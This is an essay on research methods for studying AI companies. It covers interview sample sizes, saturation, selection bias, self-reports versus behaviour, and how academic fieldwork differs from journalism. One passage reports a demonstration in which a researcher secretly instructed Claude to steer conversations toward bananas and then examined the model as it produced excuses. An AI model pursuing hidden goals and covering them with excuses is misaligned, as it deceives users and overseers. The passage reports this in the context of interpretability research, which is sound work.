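Some methodologists use similar formulas to plan studies. *A simple method to assess and report thematic saturation in qualitative research* (Guest, Namey and Chen, 2020) describes one calculation, in which a researcher needs 29 interviews to have an 80% chance of hearing at least twice about something that 10% of people share. Hennink and Kaiser (2022) object in *Sample sizes for saturation in qualitative research* that researchers rarely sample at random or know in advance how common a theme is. They think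 such formulas give a "misleading veil of scientific authenticity".

That is a good objection to using the formula to choose a sample size, but it matters less when checking a claim that something doesn't happen, because the reader can try several values of p. A researcher who deliberately looks for people likely to have had an experience can also do better than the formula suggests. In the simulations in *(I Can't Get No) Saturation* (van Rijnsoever, 2017), choosing sources for the new information they would add was much more efficient than choosing them at random.

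### Why "17 of 25 said" is not an estimate

Field and colleagues report that 17 of their 25 participants expected companies or governments to keep more of the most advanced AI systems for internal use. There are three problems with concluding from this that about 68% of AI researchers expect the same.

According to *How many cases do I need?* (Small, 2009), a researcher needs about 385 randomly chosen people from a large population to estimate a percentage to within five points at 95% confidence. For a population of only 1,000, the number is still 278. If 17 people in a random sample of 25 hold a view, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 48% to 83%.

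Colleagues also tend to resemble each other, because they have the same managers and hear the same news. Statisticians measure this with the intraclass correlation, ρ, which is 0 if colleagues are no more alike than strangers and 1 if everyone at a company gives the same answer. When a researcher interviews m people at each company, the effective sample size is:

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With a ρ of 0.2, interviews with 25 people from five companies provide about as much information as interviews with 14 unrelated people (25 / 1.8). Each further interview at the same companies adds less than the one before. With the same ρ, a researcher who interviewed every employee of a single company would learn no more about the industry than from five unrelated people, though they would learn a great deal about that company.

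Self-selection is harder to deal with. Imagine a company where 300 of 1,000 employees think managers ignore safety. If 20% of them agree to an interview, but only 10% of everyone else does, the researcher will interview 60 people who hold the view and 70 who don't. A view held by 30% of the staff then appears in 46% of the interviews. Interviewing more people in the same way would make the estimate more precise but wouldn't remove the bias.

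If people who expected more internal use were twice as likely to accept an invitation from Field and colleagues, the 68% of participants who held this view would correspond to about 52% of the people invited. But nobody knows the real ratio. Without any assumption about the 157 invitees who didn't take part, readers can conclude only that between 9% and 96% of the 182 people invited held this view. The 182 weren't a random sample of AI researchers either.

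Reporting "17 of 25" is still better than reporting "many participants", because the count shows that more than one person held the view and that it wasn't unanimous. But it shouldn't be presented as a percentage of a larger group in the paper's abstract, the press release or the next paper's literature review.

Small warns against trying to make a tiny sample look random. In an invented example, a student phones 100 random people and ends up with 35 long interviews. Her sample includes only people polite and outgoing enough to talk to a stranger for two hours, and she knows nothing about the others. Small suggests that she might do better to deliberately choose people who cover the differences she cares about. In an AI company, this could mean interviewing product managers as well as safety staff, even if managers are harder to find.

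### When interviewers stop hearing anything new

Qualitative researchers usually justify their sample sizes by saturation, the point at which further interviews bring no new themes. Guest, Bunce and Johnson (2006), in *How Many Interviews Are Enough?*, ran the best-known test of how soon this happens. They analyzed 60 interviews with women in two West African countries, six at a time, and recorded when each theme first appeared. The first six interviews contained 70% of the themes, and the first 12 contained 92%. Some later accounts give 88% for the first 12, probably because they divide by the 114 themes in all 60 interviews instead of the 109 in the first 30.

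Hennink and Kaiser compared 16 tests of this kind on interview data. Apart from a few outliers, the studies reached saturation after 9 to 17 interviews, with an average of 12 or 13. But these were mostly health studies of fairly similar people, such as patients with the same disease. In a study of four countries, 16 interviews were enough to find the main themes within each country, but finding themes that ran across countries took 20 to 40. Research on several AI companies is probably closer to the four-country study, especially if it includes engineers, lawyers and executives. The average of 27 interviews in studies of responsible AI may therefore be enough for the most common themes but not for the particular problems of one company or profession.

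Hearing about an issue also takes fewer interviews than understanding it. In one study of HIV care, nine interviews contained 91% of the issues, but the researchers needed 16 to 24 to understand what people meant by them. An interviewer at an AI company might hear "lack of time" in the first conversation and need many more to learn who sets the deadlines and which deadlines ever change.

Tests that measure saturation after the fact are flawed because, as Guest, Namey and Chen point out, they always reach 100%. They count only themes that someone in the study mentioned, so a subject that none of the 60 women brought up doesn't count as missing.

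They propose a check that researchers can use while a study is still running. The researcher counts the themes in the first few interviews, then counts how many new ones the next two or three add. If the first six contain 40 themes and the next two add two more, the new information is 5%, which meets the looser of their two thresholds. But meeting it doesn't rule out rare experiences. If 10% of staff have had an experience that hasn't come up yet, there is a 73% chance that three more interviews with randomly chosen staff will miss it too.

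Researchers often don't explain how they knew they had reached saturation. Hennink and Kaiser cite a review of 83 qualitative studies, none of which explained this. In *To saturate or not to saturate?*, Braun and Clarke suspect that many researchers choose a sample size for practical reasons and then claim saturation because reviewers and quality checklists ask for it. They note that another paper cites them as recommending at least 12 interviews to reach saturation, though they never said this.

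Braun and Clarke's main objection is that researchers create themes by interpreting what people said, rather than finding them already in the transcripts, so someone who keeps thinking about the same interviews can always find new meanings. They also think the tests make saturation too easy to reach. If researchers ask everyone the same questions and then use those questions as themes, few new themes are likely to appear. Braun and Clarke prefer the idea of *information power*, meaning that a researcher needs fewer participants when each has more to say that is relevant to the question.

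Their objection is convincing for themes such as "ethics work feels like a personal burden", which depend on how a researcher interprets what people say. It matters less for factual questions, such as whether a company has a release committee. But saturation doesn't help much with those either, because one committee member knows more about the committee than 30 people who have never attended. In both cases, saturation shows only that these participants have stopped saying new things in answer to these questions. A researcher who has interviewed only safety staff still doesn't know what managers would add.

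### Carrying an explanation to other companies

The methodologist Robert Yin distinguishes statistical generalization, which estimates how common something is in a population, from *analytic generalization*, which applies a mechanism or explanation from one case to others. Small's argument builds on Yin's work and on an earlier argument by the anthropologist Clyde Mitchell.

Looking for a typical case doesn't help. Small imagines interviewing a woman who matches the American average in age, education and income about whether Turkey should join the European Union. Nobody would treat her answer as America's opinion, even after 200 more hours of interviews. A lab of average size and age is likewise a poor guide to other labs. An unusual case can be more useful because it may separate causes that normally occur together.

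Small also distinguishes a good hypothesis from a bad one. If one lab cut its safety tests short, it would be a bad hypothesis that all labs do, since nothing about the first lab gives a reason to expect this elsewhere. A better hypothesis has the form "when X happens, whether Y follows depends on W". For example, when a rival announces a launch, whether managers cut tests short may depend on whether the testers can block a release. This hypothesis explains why tests were cut short at one lab and predicts where the same should and shouldn't happen at others.

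The next step is to choose cases that could prove the hypothesis wrong. Yin calls it *literal replication* when a researcher picks a similar case and expects the same result, and *theoretical replication* when the researcher picks a different case and expects a different result.

Ali and colleagues thought reorganizations hurt ethics staff because these staff rely on relationships instead of formal authority. For a literal replication, a researcher would study another company where ethics staff have to persuade people, and expect reorganizations to set them back too. For a theoretical replication, the researcher would study a company where ethics staff can block a release, and expect reorganizations to do much less damage. If reorganizations did as much damage there, the explanation would need changing. Studying two well-chosen companies would test the explanation better than doing ten more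 interviews at the first.

In Small's version for interviews, each person is a separate case, and what the researcher learns from one determines whom to interview next and what to ask. Small and some students studied how mothers at New York daycare centers made friends. After a few dozen interviews, they had found six or seven ways, such as fundraisers and compulsory meetings, and later interviews added no more. They couldn't tell, and weren't trying to find out, what share of mothers made friends at fundraisers.

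Small goes too far in suggesting that such interviews can give as much confidence in a cause as a series of experiments. He compares them to the work of a hypothetical researcher who repeatedly tests whether a reminder of stereotypes lowers people's exam scores. An experimenter can give the reminder to one group and withhold it from another, but an interviewer has to rely largely on people's own explanations of what affected them. Experiments can also mislead, and several large later studies of stereotype effects have found little or no effect. An interview study can produce a good explanation, and replication can make it more believable, but a researcher would still want documents or observations to confirm that the supposed cause came first.

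### Whether people do what they say

All of this assumes that participants describe their companies accurately. Jerolmack and Khan argue in *Talk Is Cheap* (2014) that sociologists make this assumption far too readily. They use the term *attitudinal fallacy* for inferring how people behave in real situations from what they say.

They cite a 1930s study in which Richard LaPiere traveled around the United States with a Chinese couple. On 251 visits to hotels, restaurants and campgrounds, only one business refused to serve them. When LaPiere later asked the same businesses whether they would accept a Chinese guest, only one said yes. Their evidence also includes a more recent study in which employers' survey answers suggested that 61.7% would call back a Black applicant with a criminal record. When such applicants applied, 14.7% of employers called back.

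LaPiere's hotel owners behaved better than their answers suggested, while the employers behaved worse, so researchers can't correct for the gap by assuming that everybody exaggerates their virtue. Jerolmack and Khan believe people's behavior depends heavily on the situation, and an interview is very different from a job application or a product launch. They don't think the gap is mostly due to lying. They cite a study of factory workers who exaggerated how often they attended union meetings. The researcher thought the workers were really answering how often they ought to attend. A product manager asked how often the team consults its ethics reviewers could easily do the same.

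Jerolmack and Khan note, though, that what people say about voting quite closely matches what they do. They also accept that interviews can help reconstruct past events and practices that a researcher can't observe. They say researchers should either present their findings as what people say, or show that this kind of statement predicts behavior.

*Methodological Pluralism and the Possibilities and Limits of Interviewing* (Lamont and Swidler, 2014) replies that whether people's attitudes match their behavior is too narrow a test of interviewing. Interviews can show how people divide the world into categories, whom they look down on and what they think a good life is. These things may never come up while an ethnographer is watching. An interviewer can also plan comparisons between groups, whereas an ethnographer depends more on which places let them in and whom they happen to meet.

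They add that an observer can miss important parts of a situation. An ethnographer in a release meeting might see an engineer stay silent and conclude that the engineer agreed. In an interview, the same engineer might explain that their visa depended on the job, or that they had raised the problem a month earlier and given up.

Lamont and Swidler concede that interviews have other weaknesses. People tend to make their lives sound more coherent than they were. Someone who left a lab over safety may describe every earlier disagreement as a step toward leaving, even if it seemed minor at the time. Interviews can also lead researchers to explain events by individual traits, such as how brave or persuasive an ethics worker is, and to overlook the organization around them.

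Jerolmack and Khan have the better argument about how to study a company's behavior, since Lamont and Swidler mostly defend interviews for other purposes. But Jerolmack and Khan's strongest evidence concerns what people say they would do or usually do, and it is weaker against a detailed account of a particular event that the speaker witnessed. This is another reason to ask employees about the last launch rather than whether the company would delay a dangerous model. Their answer to the hypothetical question is evidence of how much they trust the company.

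### Twelve employees at one firm

Suppose the lab at the start of this section has 2,000 employees and released eight models last year. The 12 participants, whom the researcher found through referrals, were five safety staff, four engineers and three product managers. Nine said that managers sometimes cut safety tests short to meet a launch date. Four of the nine had worked on the same launch in March and described how it happened there. Six thought the reason was a competitor's upcoming model release. Nobody reported retaliation for objecting.

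| Sentence in the paper | Do the interviews support it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "Nine of the 12 people we interviewed said managers sometimes cut tests short." | Yes | It describes only the interviews |
| "Managers cut tests short before the March launch." | Yes, if the four saw it themselves | It needs good witnesses, not a large sample |
| "Most employees believe managers cut tests short." | No | Even a random sample would leave a range of 47–91%, and this one came from referrals |
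| "Managers usually cut tests short." | No | The nine people could all have one or two launches in mind |
| "Managers cut tests short because of competitors." | Only as the employees' explanation | The researcher hasn't compared launches with and without a competitor |
| "Employees can object without retaliation." | No | Up to 22% could have suffered it even if the sample were random, and some may have left |
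| "Labs are more likely to cut tests short when testers can't block a release." | As a hypothesis | Other labs could prove it wrong |
| "AI companies cut safety tests short." | Only as "at least one AI company" | The study covers one company |

The sentence about the March launch is the most valuable, so the researcher should put the most effort into checking it. If four people heard the story from the same colleague, they count as only one source. The researcher can ask each of them how they know, and whether they remember details the others didn't mention. Documents would be stronger evidence, such as a test plan that lists ten days of testing and a report that covers only four.

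The researcher could also make a sound claim about frequency without more interviews, by counting launches instead of people. The lab had only eight launches last year, and 12 well-chosen employees could easily have firsthand knowledge of all of them. If they described shortened tests before six, the researcher could report that managers cut tests short before six of the eight launches. That figure would have no sampling error, because it covers every launch. The employees could still be mistaken, but the researcher could check eight launches against documents far more easily than the opinions of 2,000 employees.

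## How fieldwork differs from journalism

Journalists and sociologists follow professional rules that guard against different mistakes. A reporter who heard that managers had cut safety tests short before a product launch would look for the test report, ask the company for comment and name the company in the story. A sociologist who heard the same thing would probably hide the company's name and might never ask for its side.

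In *Slow Journalism*, Ted Conover (2023) compares those rules from a journalist's point of view. He worked as a guard at Sing Sing prison to write a book about it, and now teaches ethnography to journalism students. The table combines his observations with the usual practice in studies of AI practitioners.

| | Academic fieldwork | Journalism |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Why something happens, and where else it might | What happened at a particular company |
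| Choice of people | Researchers say how they recruited participants | Reporters look for people who know, and rarely say how they found them |
| Consent | An ethics committee approves a consent procedure | Reporter and source agree on terms |
| Recording | Transcripts or field notes | Recordings, notes and documents |
| Naming | Pseudonyms, usually for the company too | Real names, with exceptions for people at risk |
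| Checking of facts | Peer reviewers examine the method and argument | The best magazines employ fact-checkers |
| Right to reply | Participants sometimes review their quotations | Reporters normally ask the people and companies they criticize |
| Time to publication | Months or years | Hours to months, or years for a book |
| Correction | Journals can retract papers, but masking leaves outsiders little to dispute | Outlets publish corrections and sometimes retract stories |
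| What a reader can verify | Whom the researcher asked, and what | Names, dates and public documents |

Almost every row has exceptions. Reporters often leave AI lab employees unnamed because the employees could be fired, though they still name the lab. Field notes can be less exact than the table suggests. *Ethnography, Data Transparency, and the Information Age* (Murphy, Jerolmack and Smith, 2021) reports that many ethnographers still reconstruct quotations from memory.

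American federal rules exempt journalism from ethics review. Conover has heard that one reason is that reporters can't hold most news for the weeks or months a committee would take. Reporters instead agree on terms with each source. "Off the record" means they can't publish the information, and "on background" usually means they can publish it without naming the source.

Researchers and journalists have nearly opposite rules about showing drafts to the people they interview. Field and colleagues let participants review their quotations, but journalists traditionally don't show sources a story before publication, because sources may ask for changes that suit them and not the reader. Magazine fact-checkers do call the people in a story, but they usually paraphrase what it says about them, which gives a powerful subject less chance to soften an accurate account.

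### Whether systematic research is more accurate

If a reporter interviews 90 people and quotes 20, readers can't tell whether the other 70 agreed. Researchers who do systematic interviews say how they found people, ask everyone the same core questions and code every transcript, including those that contradict the main finding. Field and colleagues, for example, counted both the participants who expected labs to release their best research models and those who didn't.

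Conover thinks journalists would resist sharing their notes, partly because readers might ask why they chose one quotation over another. The question is reasonable, and sociologists, at least, expect reviewers to ask it.

But a systematic procedure doesn't make participants' statements true. If an engineer misremembers who canceled a test, a researcher can still transcribe and code the mistake correctly. Interview researchers rarely report checking an individual participant's account against documents. They also seldom ask the company to respond, which is hard to do without revealing that its employees have talked. Readers of Ali and colleagues' study, for example, can't ask the intern's three bosses for their version.

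Masking can also add deliberate errors. In *Journalism vs. Ethnography* (Social Science Space, 2020), the law professor Steven Lubet describes how The Atlantic retracted an article about wealthy parents and youth sports after discovering, among other errors, that one mother's son didn't exist. The writer had allegedly added him to protect the family's anonymity.

Some ethnographers would have considered this ordinary masking. In *Forgive and Remember*, a study of how surgeons train, the sociologist Charles Bosk described a female resident as a man. Murphy and Jerolmack's *Ethnographic Masking in an Era of Data Transparency* notes that Bosk waited almost 30 years to reveal that she had been the only woman in the group. Until then, readers could not ask whether her gender had affected how the surgeons treated her. Bosk later thought gender had been central to life in the hospital.

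Systematic procedures mainly keep researchers from choosing only the evidence that suits them, while fact-checking catches false statements. A study can select its evidence fairly and still repeat false statements, or the reverse.

### Three reporters and what they would need

Ethnography requires more than many interviews. Conover quotes the sociologist Mitchell Duneier, who says it reveals understandings that emerge "only after countless interactions over the course of time". Ethnographers don't have to hide their subjects' names. Colin Jerolmack let the people in his ethnography *The Global Pigeon* choose whether to be named, and only one asked for anonymity.

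Karen Hao's *Empire of AI* (2025) is a history of OpenAI. Hao interviewed more than 90 of the company's current and former executives and employees, according to The Nation (2025). According to the *Empire of AI* entry on Kris Yotam's wiki, she interviewed about 260 people in total and also used correspondence and other documents. By comparison, Field and colleagues interviewed 11 current and former employees of all the frontier labs combined.

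Unhappy employees may have been more willing to talk to Hao, but this matters less for a history of particular events than for an estimate of what staff think. Hao's book is closer to Diane Vaughan's study of NASA than to Gideon Kunda's year inside an engineering company. To make it an ethnography, Hao would have had to spend months watching ordinary work at OpenAI and use what she saw to explain something about organizations in general.

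Gideon Lewis-Kraus reported from inside Anthropic for his February 2026 New Yorker article on the company, but it limited what he could see. In Texas Public Radio's *Do the people building the AI chatbot Claude understand what they've created?* (2026), he describes months of reporting, two floors open to visitors and "gracious and gentle and firm PR minders". He observed the researcher Josh Batson directly, but in a demonstration for a visitor. Batson secretly instructed Claude to steer every conversation toward bananas, then used an internal tool to examine what was happening in the model as it generated excuses.

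Lewis-Kraus also said that almost everyone at Anthropic felt the company and the industry were moving too fast. Some employees told him openly that they should slow down or even stop. They probably meant it, but Anthropic justifies building AI partly by saying that others would do it less carefully, so employees risked little by saying that everybody should slow down together. His impression that everyone there trusts each other is weaker evidence, since a visitor with minders probably wouldn't see many arguments. An ethnographer would need to attend ordinary meetings without minders, for long enough that people stopped behaving as they do for guests, and record who disagreed.

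Jasmine Sun knows AI researchers socially, and her "anthropology of disruption" relies on that closeness, which Lewis-Kraus lacked. She told 80,000 Hours that she had held hour-long, off-the-record talks with friends, acquaintances and strangers from frontier labs. She asked them what advice they would give an ordinary 17-year-old who gets Bs and doesn't think much about AI, and almost everyone said they had no idea.

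Asking many people the same question is close to a semi-structured interview, and Sun's question is better than most because it gets people to apply a grand theory to somebody they might know. But Sun didn't say how many people she asked, and the off-the-record rule keeps readers from seeing full answers. To turn these conversations into ethnography, she would need permission to quote people without naming them, a count of participants, and notes on what they did as well as what they said.

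Sun checks her work by putting the same questions to independent experts and trying to talk to every group with a stake in the subject. She also sometimes asks Claude whether all those groups would consider a draft fair, though asking the groups themselves would be a better test.

### The dispute over *On the Run*

Sociologists have argued about fact-checking for a decade, mostly because of Alice Goffman's *On the Run* (2014). Goffman spent six years in a Black neighborhood of Philadelphia, observing young men who were trying to avoid the police. She wrote that it was standard practice for officers to stand outside hospitals serving poor Black communities and check the identity of men going in.

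Lubet (2018), in *Are Ethnographers Ever Wrong?*, explains how he checked Goffman's claim for his book *Interrogating Ethnography*. Goffman hadn't named the hospitals, so Lubet contacted staff at every hospital in the city that fit her description, and all of them denied it. A former deputy mayor told him, "It is not a practice, period." A senior police officer and two experienced public defenders also rejected the claim. The defenders are probably the best witnesses, since they represent people the police arrest and have little reason to protect officers. Goffman had burned her field notes, so nobody could compare the claim with what she wrote at the time.

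In *Interrogating Ethnography* (Social Science Space, 2018), a review of Lubet's book, the sociologist Robert Dingwall replied that hospitals would naturally deny such a thing. Officials may also simply not know, and Dingwall cited Vaughan's study of a pharmacy chain whose senior managers and lawyers didn't know that lower-level managers were committing billing fraud. He suggested that Goffman's informants might have seen police who were in emergency rooms for ordinary reasons and wrongly concluded that the police were checking everyone.

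Dingwall's warning about official denials applies well to AI companies, where a press officer may not know what a manager told the safety team. But his explanation doesn't make Goffman's sentence accurate. If the men were mistaken, the police weren't doing what she said they did. Lubet accepts that the men feared arrest at hospitals, and objects only that Goffman reported the cause of their fear as fact.

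Lubet (2021), in *Parsing Fact and Perception in Ethnography*, says he checked more than 50 urban ethnographies and found factual problems in about half, often because the researcher hadn't separated what they saw from what they heard. That doesn't mean half of the claims were wrong, and without a similar check of journalists' books, it doesn't show that journalists do better. The distinction between seeing and hearing is still worth making, because "the chief executive cut the safety budget" and "safety staff believe the chief executive cut their budget" need different evidence, though both can be useful findings.

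Other critics came from within sociology. Jerolmack and Murphy (2019), in *The Ethical Dilemmas and Social Scientific Trade-offs of Masking in Ethnography*, questioned whether masking is either ethically necessary or scientifically harmless. Jerolmack wanted to study how fracking had changed Williamsport, Pennsylvania, and found an ethnography of the area written just before the drilling began. But it disguised so many people, organizations and events that he couldn't properly compare the town before and after. Jerolmack thinks researchers should name people and places unless there is a good reason not to. He says three university ethics boards have let him do so. Murphy also wants less masking but would decide case by case, with the participants.

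*Trust-Building vs. "Just Trust Me"* (Pugh and Mosseri, 2023) argues that fact-checkers would miss much of what ethnographers discover. In an earlier study by Allison Pugh, low-income parents often said they bought their children a lot but bought little, while affluent parents said they bought little, though their children's bedrooms were very full. These contradictions were the finding, because they showed how each group feared being seen. A fact-checker who called the parents to resolve them would have insulted the parents and learned less.

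Pugh and Mosseri also defend using pseudonyms even when colleagues can guess who someone is, because the colleagues still can't be certain. They describe a family in another sociologist's study who were excited about the coming book, then felt it made them look like child abusers. If the family had agreed to be named, they couldn't have become anonymous again.

These arguments are strong for private life and for individual employees, but much weaker for the conduct of companies. Whether a safety team received its computers is a fact that doesn't depend on how anyone sees themselves, and a company doesn't need the protection that a family does. The two sides also agree more than it seems. Murphy, Jerolmack and Smith accept that ethnographers should verify some accounts, and Pugh and Mosseri admit that Matthew Desmond's *Evicted* kept its many voices even though he hired a fact-checker.

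Cost is a better objection. In *Ethnography in the Open Science and Digital Age*, Jerolmack, Murphy and Reyes (2024) note the worry that demands for transparency would penalize scholars who can't afford a fact-checker. A doctoral student could still ask a colleague to check the ten claims that matter most.

### A safety team without its computers

Suppose a lab announces that its safety team will get 10% of its computing power. A year later, a member of the team says managers refused to provide it.

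A reporter would first find out exactly what the company had promised, then look for a second person with firsthand knowledge of the refusal. The best evidence would be a written request and the reply. Before publishing, the reporter would ask the company for comment, and the answer might change the story. The company could say that it had promised 10% of the chips it bought that year, not 10% of all its chips, and that the team had received them. The reporter would have to check this against the announcement.

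A reporter's story might appear within weeks, naming the company and citing "three people familiar with the matter". If the company disputed it, the reporter could rely on documents and on an editor who knew who the sources were. A shield law might also protect the reporter, but it probably wouldn't cover a sociologist. If the story was wrong, the company could point to the mistake and ask for a correction.

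A sociologist would spend the first months getting ethics approval and recruiting people, ideally including the managers who allocate computers. They would ask everyone about their last few requests for computers and what happened to each. Suppose managers had refused 14 of the safety team's 20 requests, but also 28 of 40 from other research teams. That is 70% of each group's requests, so the safety team wasn't treated worse than its colleagues. The company might still have broken its promise, but the explanation would be a general shortage, not hostility to safety. A reporter whose three sources were all on the safety team could easily miss this.

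Publication would be harder for the sociologist than for the journalist. If only one lab has ever promised its safety team a fixed share, a paper that mentions the promise identifies the lab, and the team may be small enough to identify participants too. The sociologist could ask participants for permission to name the lab, or leave out the promise, which would remove much of the paper's point. If the company guessed that the paper was about it and denied the claims, the sociologist could explain how the study was done but couldn't release the supporting transcripts. Unless the sociologist had also seen the records, it would therefore be safer to write that staff described refusals than that refusals occurred.

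### Which questions suit which method

Journalists are usually better at establishing what happened in a particular case, who made the decision and whether the company broke a public promise. They can also publish while the decision might still change. Sociologists are better able to explain how a company normally makes such decisions, what employees take for granted and whether one team's experience is unusual.

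Academic researchers are more likely than journalists to record that nothing went wrong. Journalists have little reason to report that a safety team got its computers on time, so someone who relied on news reports would hear about far more broken promises than kept ones. A sociologist who asked about each of the team's requests would count both.

Reporters and sociologists could easily borrow from each other's methods. A reporter who has interviewed 30 employees can ask them all the same question and publish how many agreed and disagreed. A sociologist can note, for each important claim, whether the speaker saw it happen, and ask for a supporting document. The consent form could allow a fact-checker, bound by the same promise of confidentiality, to call participants. The sociologist could also ask the company a general question about how it allocates computing power, which wouldn't reveal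 who had complained.

News reports can give a sociologist dates and events to ask about, and interviews at several labs can then show whether similar things happen elsewhere. But a news story and an academic paper that agree may both rely on the same two former employees, and readers can't tell if neither names its sources. Sociologists can ask participants whether they have told the same story to a reporter, and publish how many said yes.
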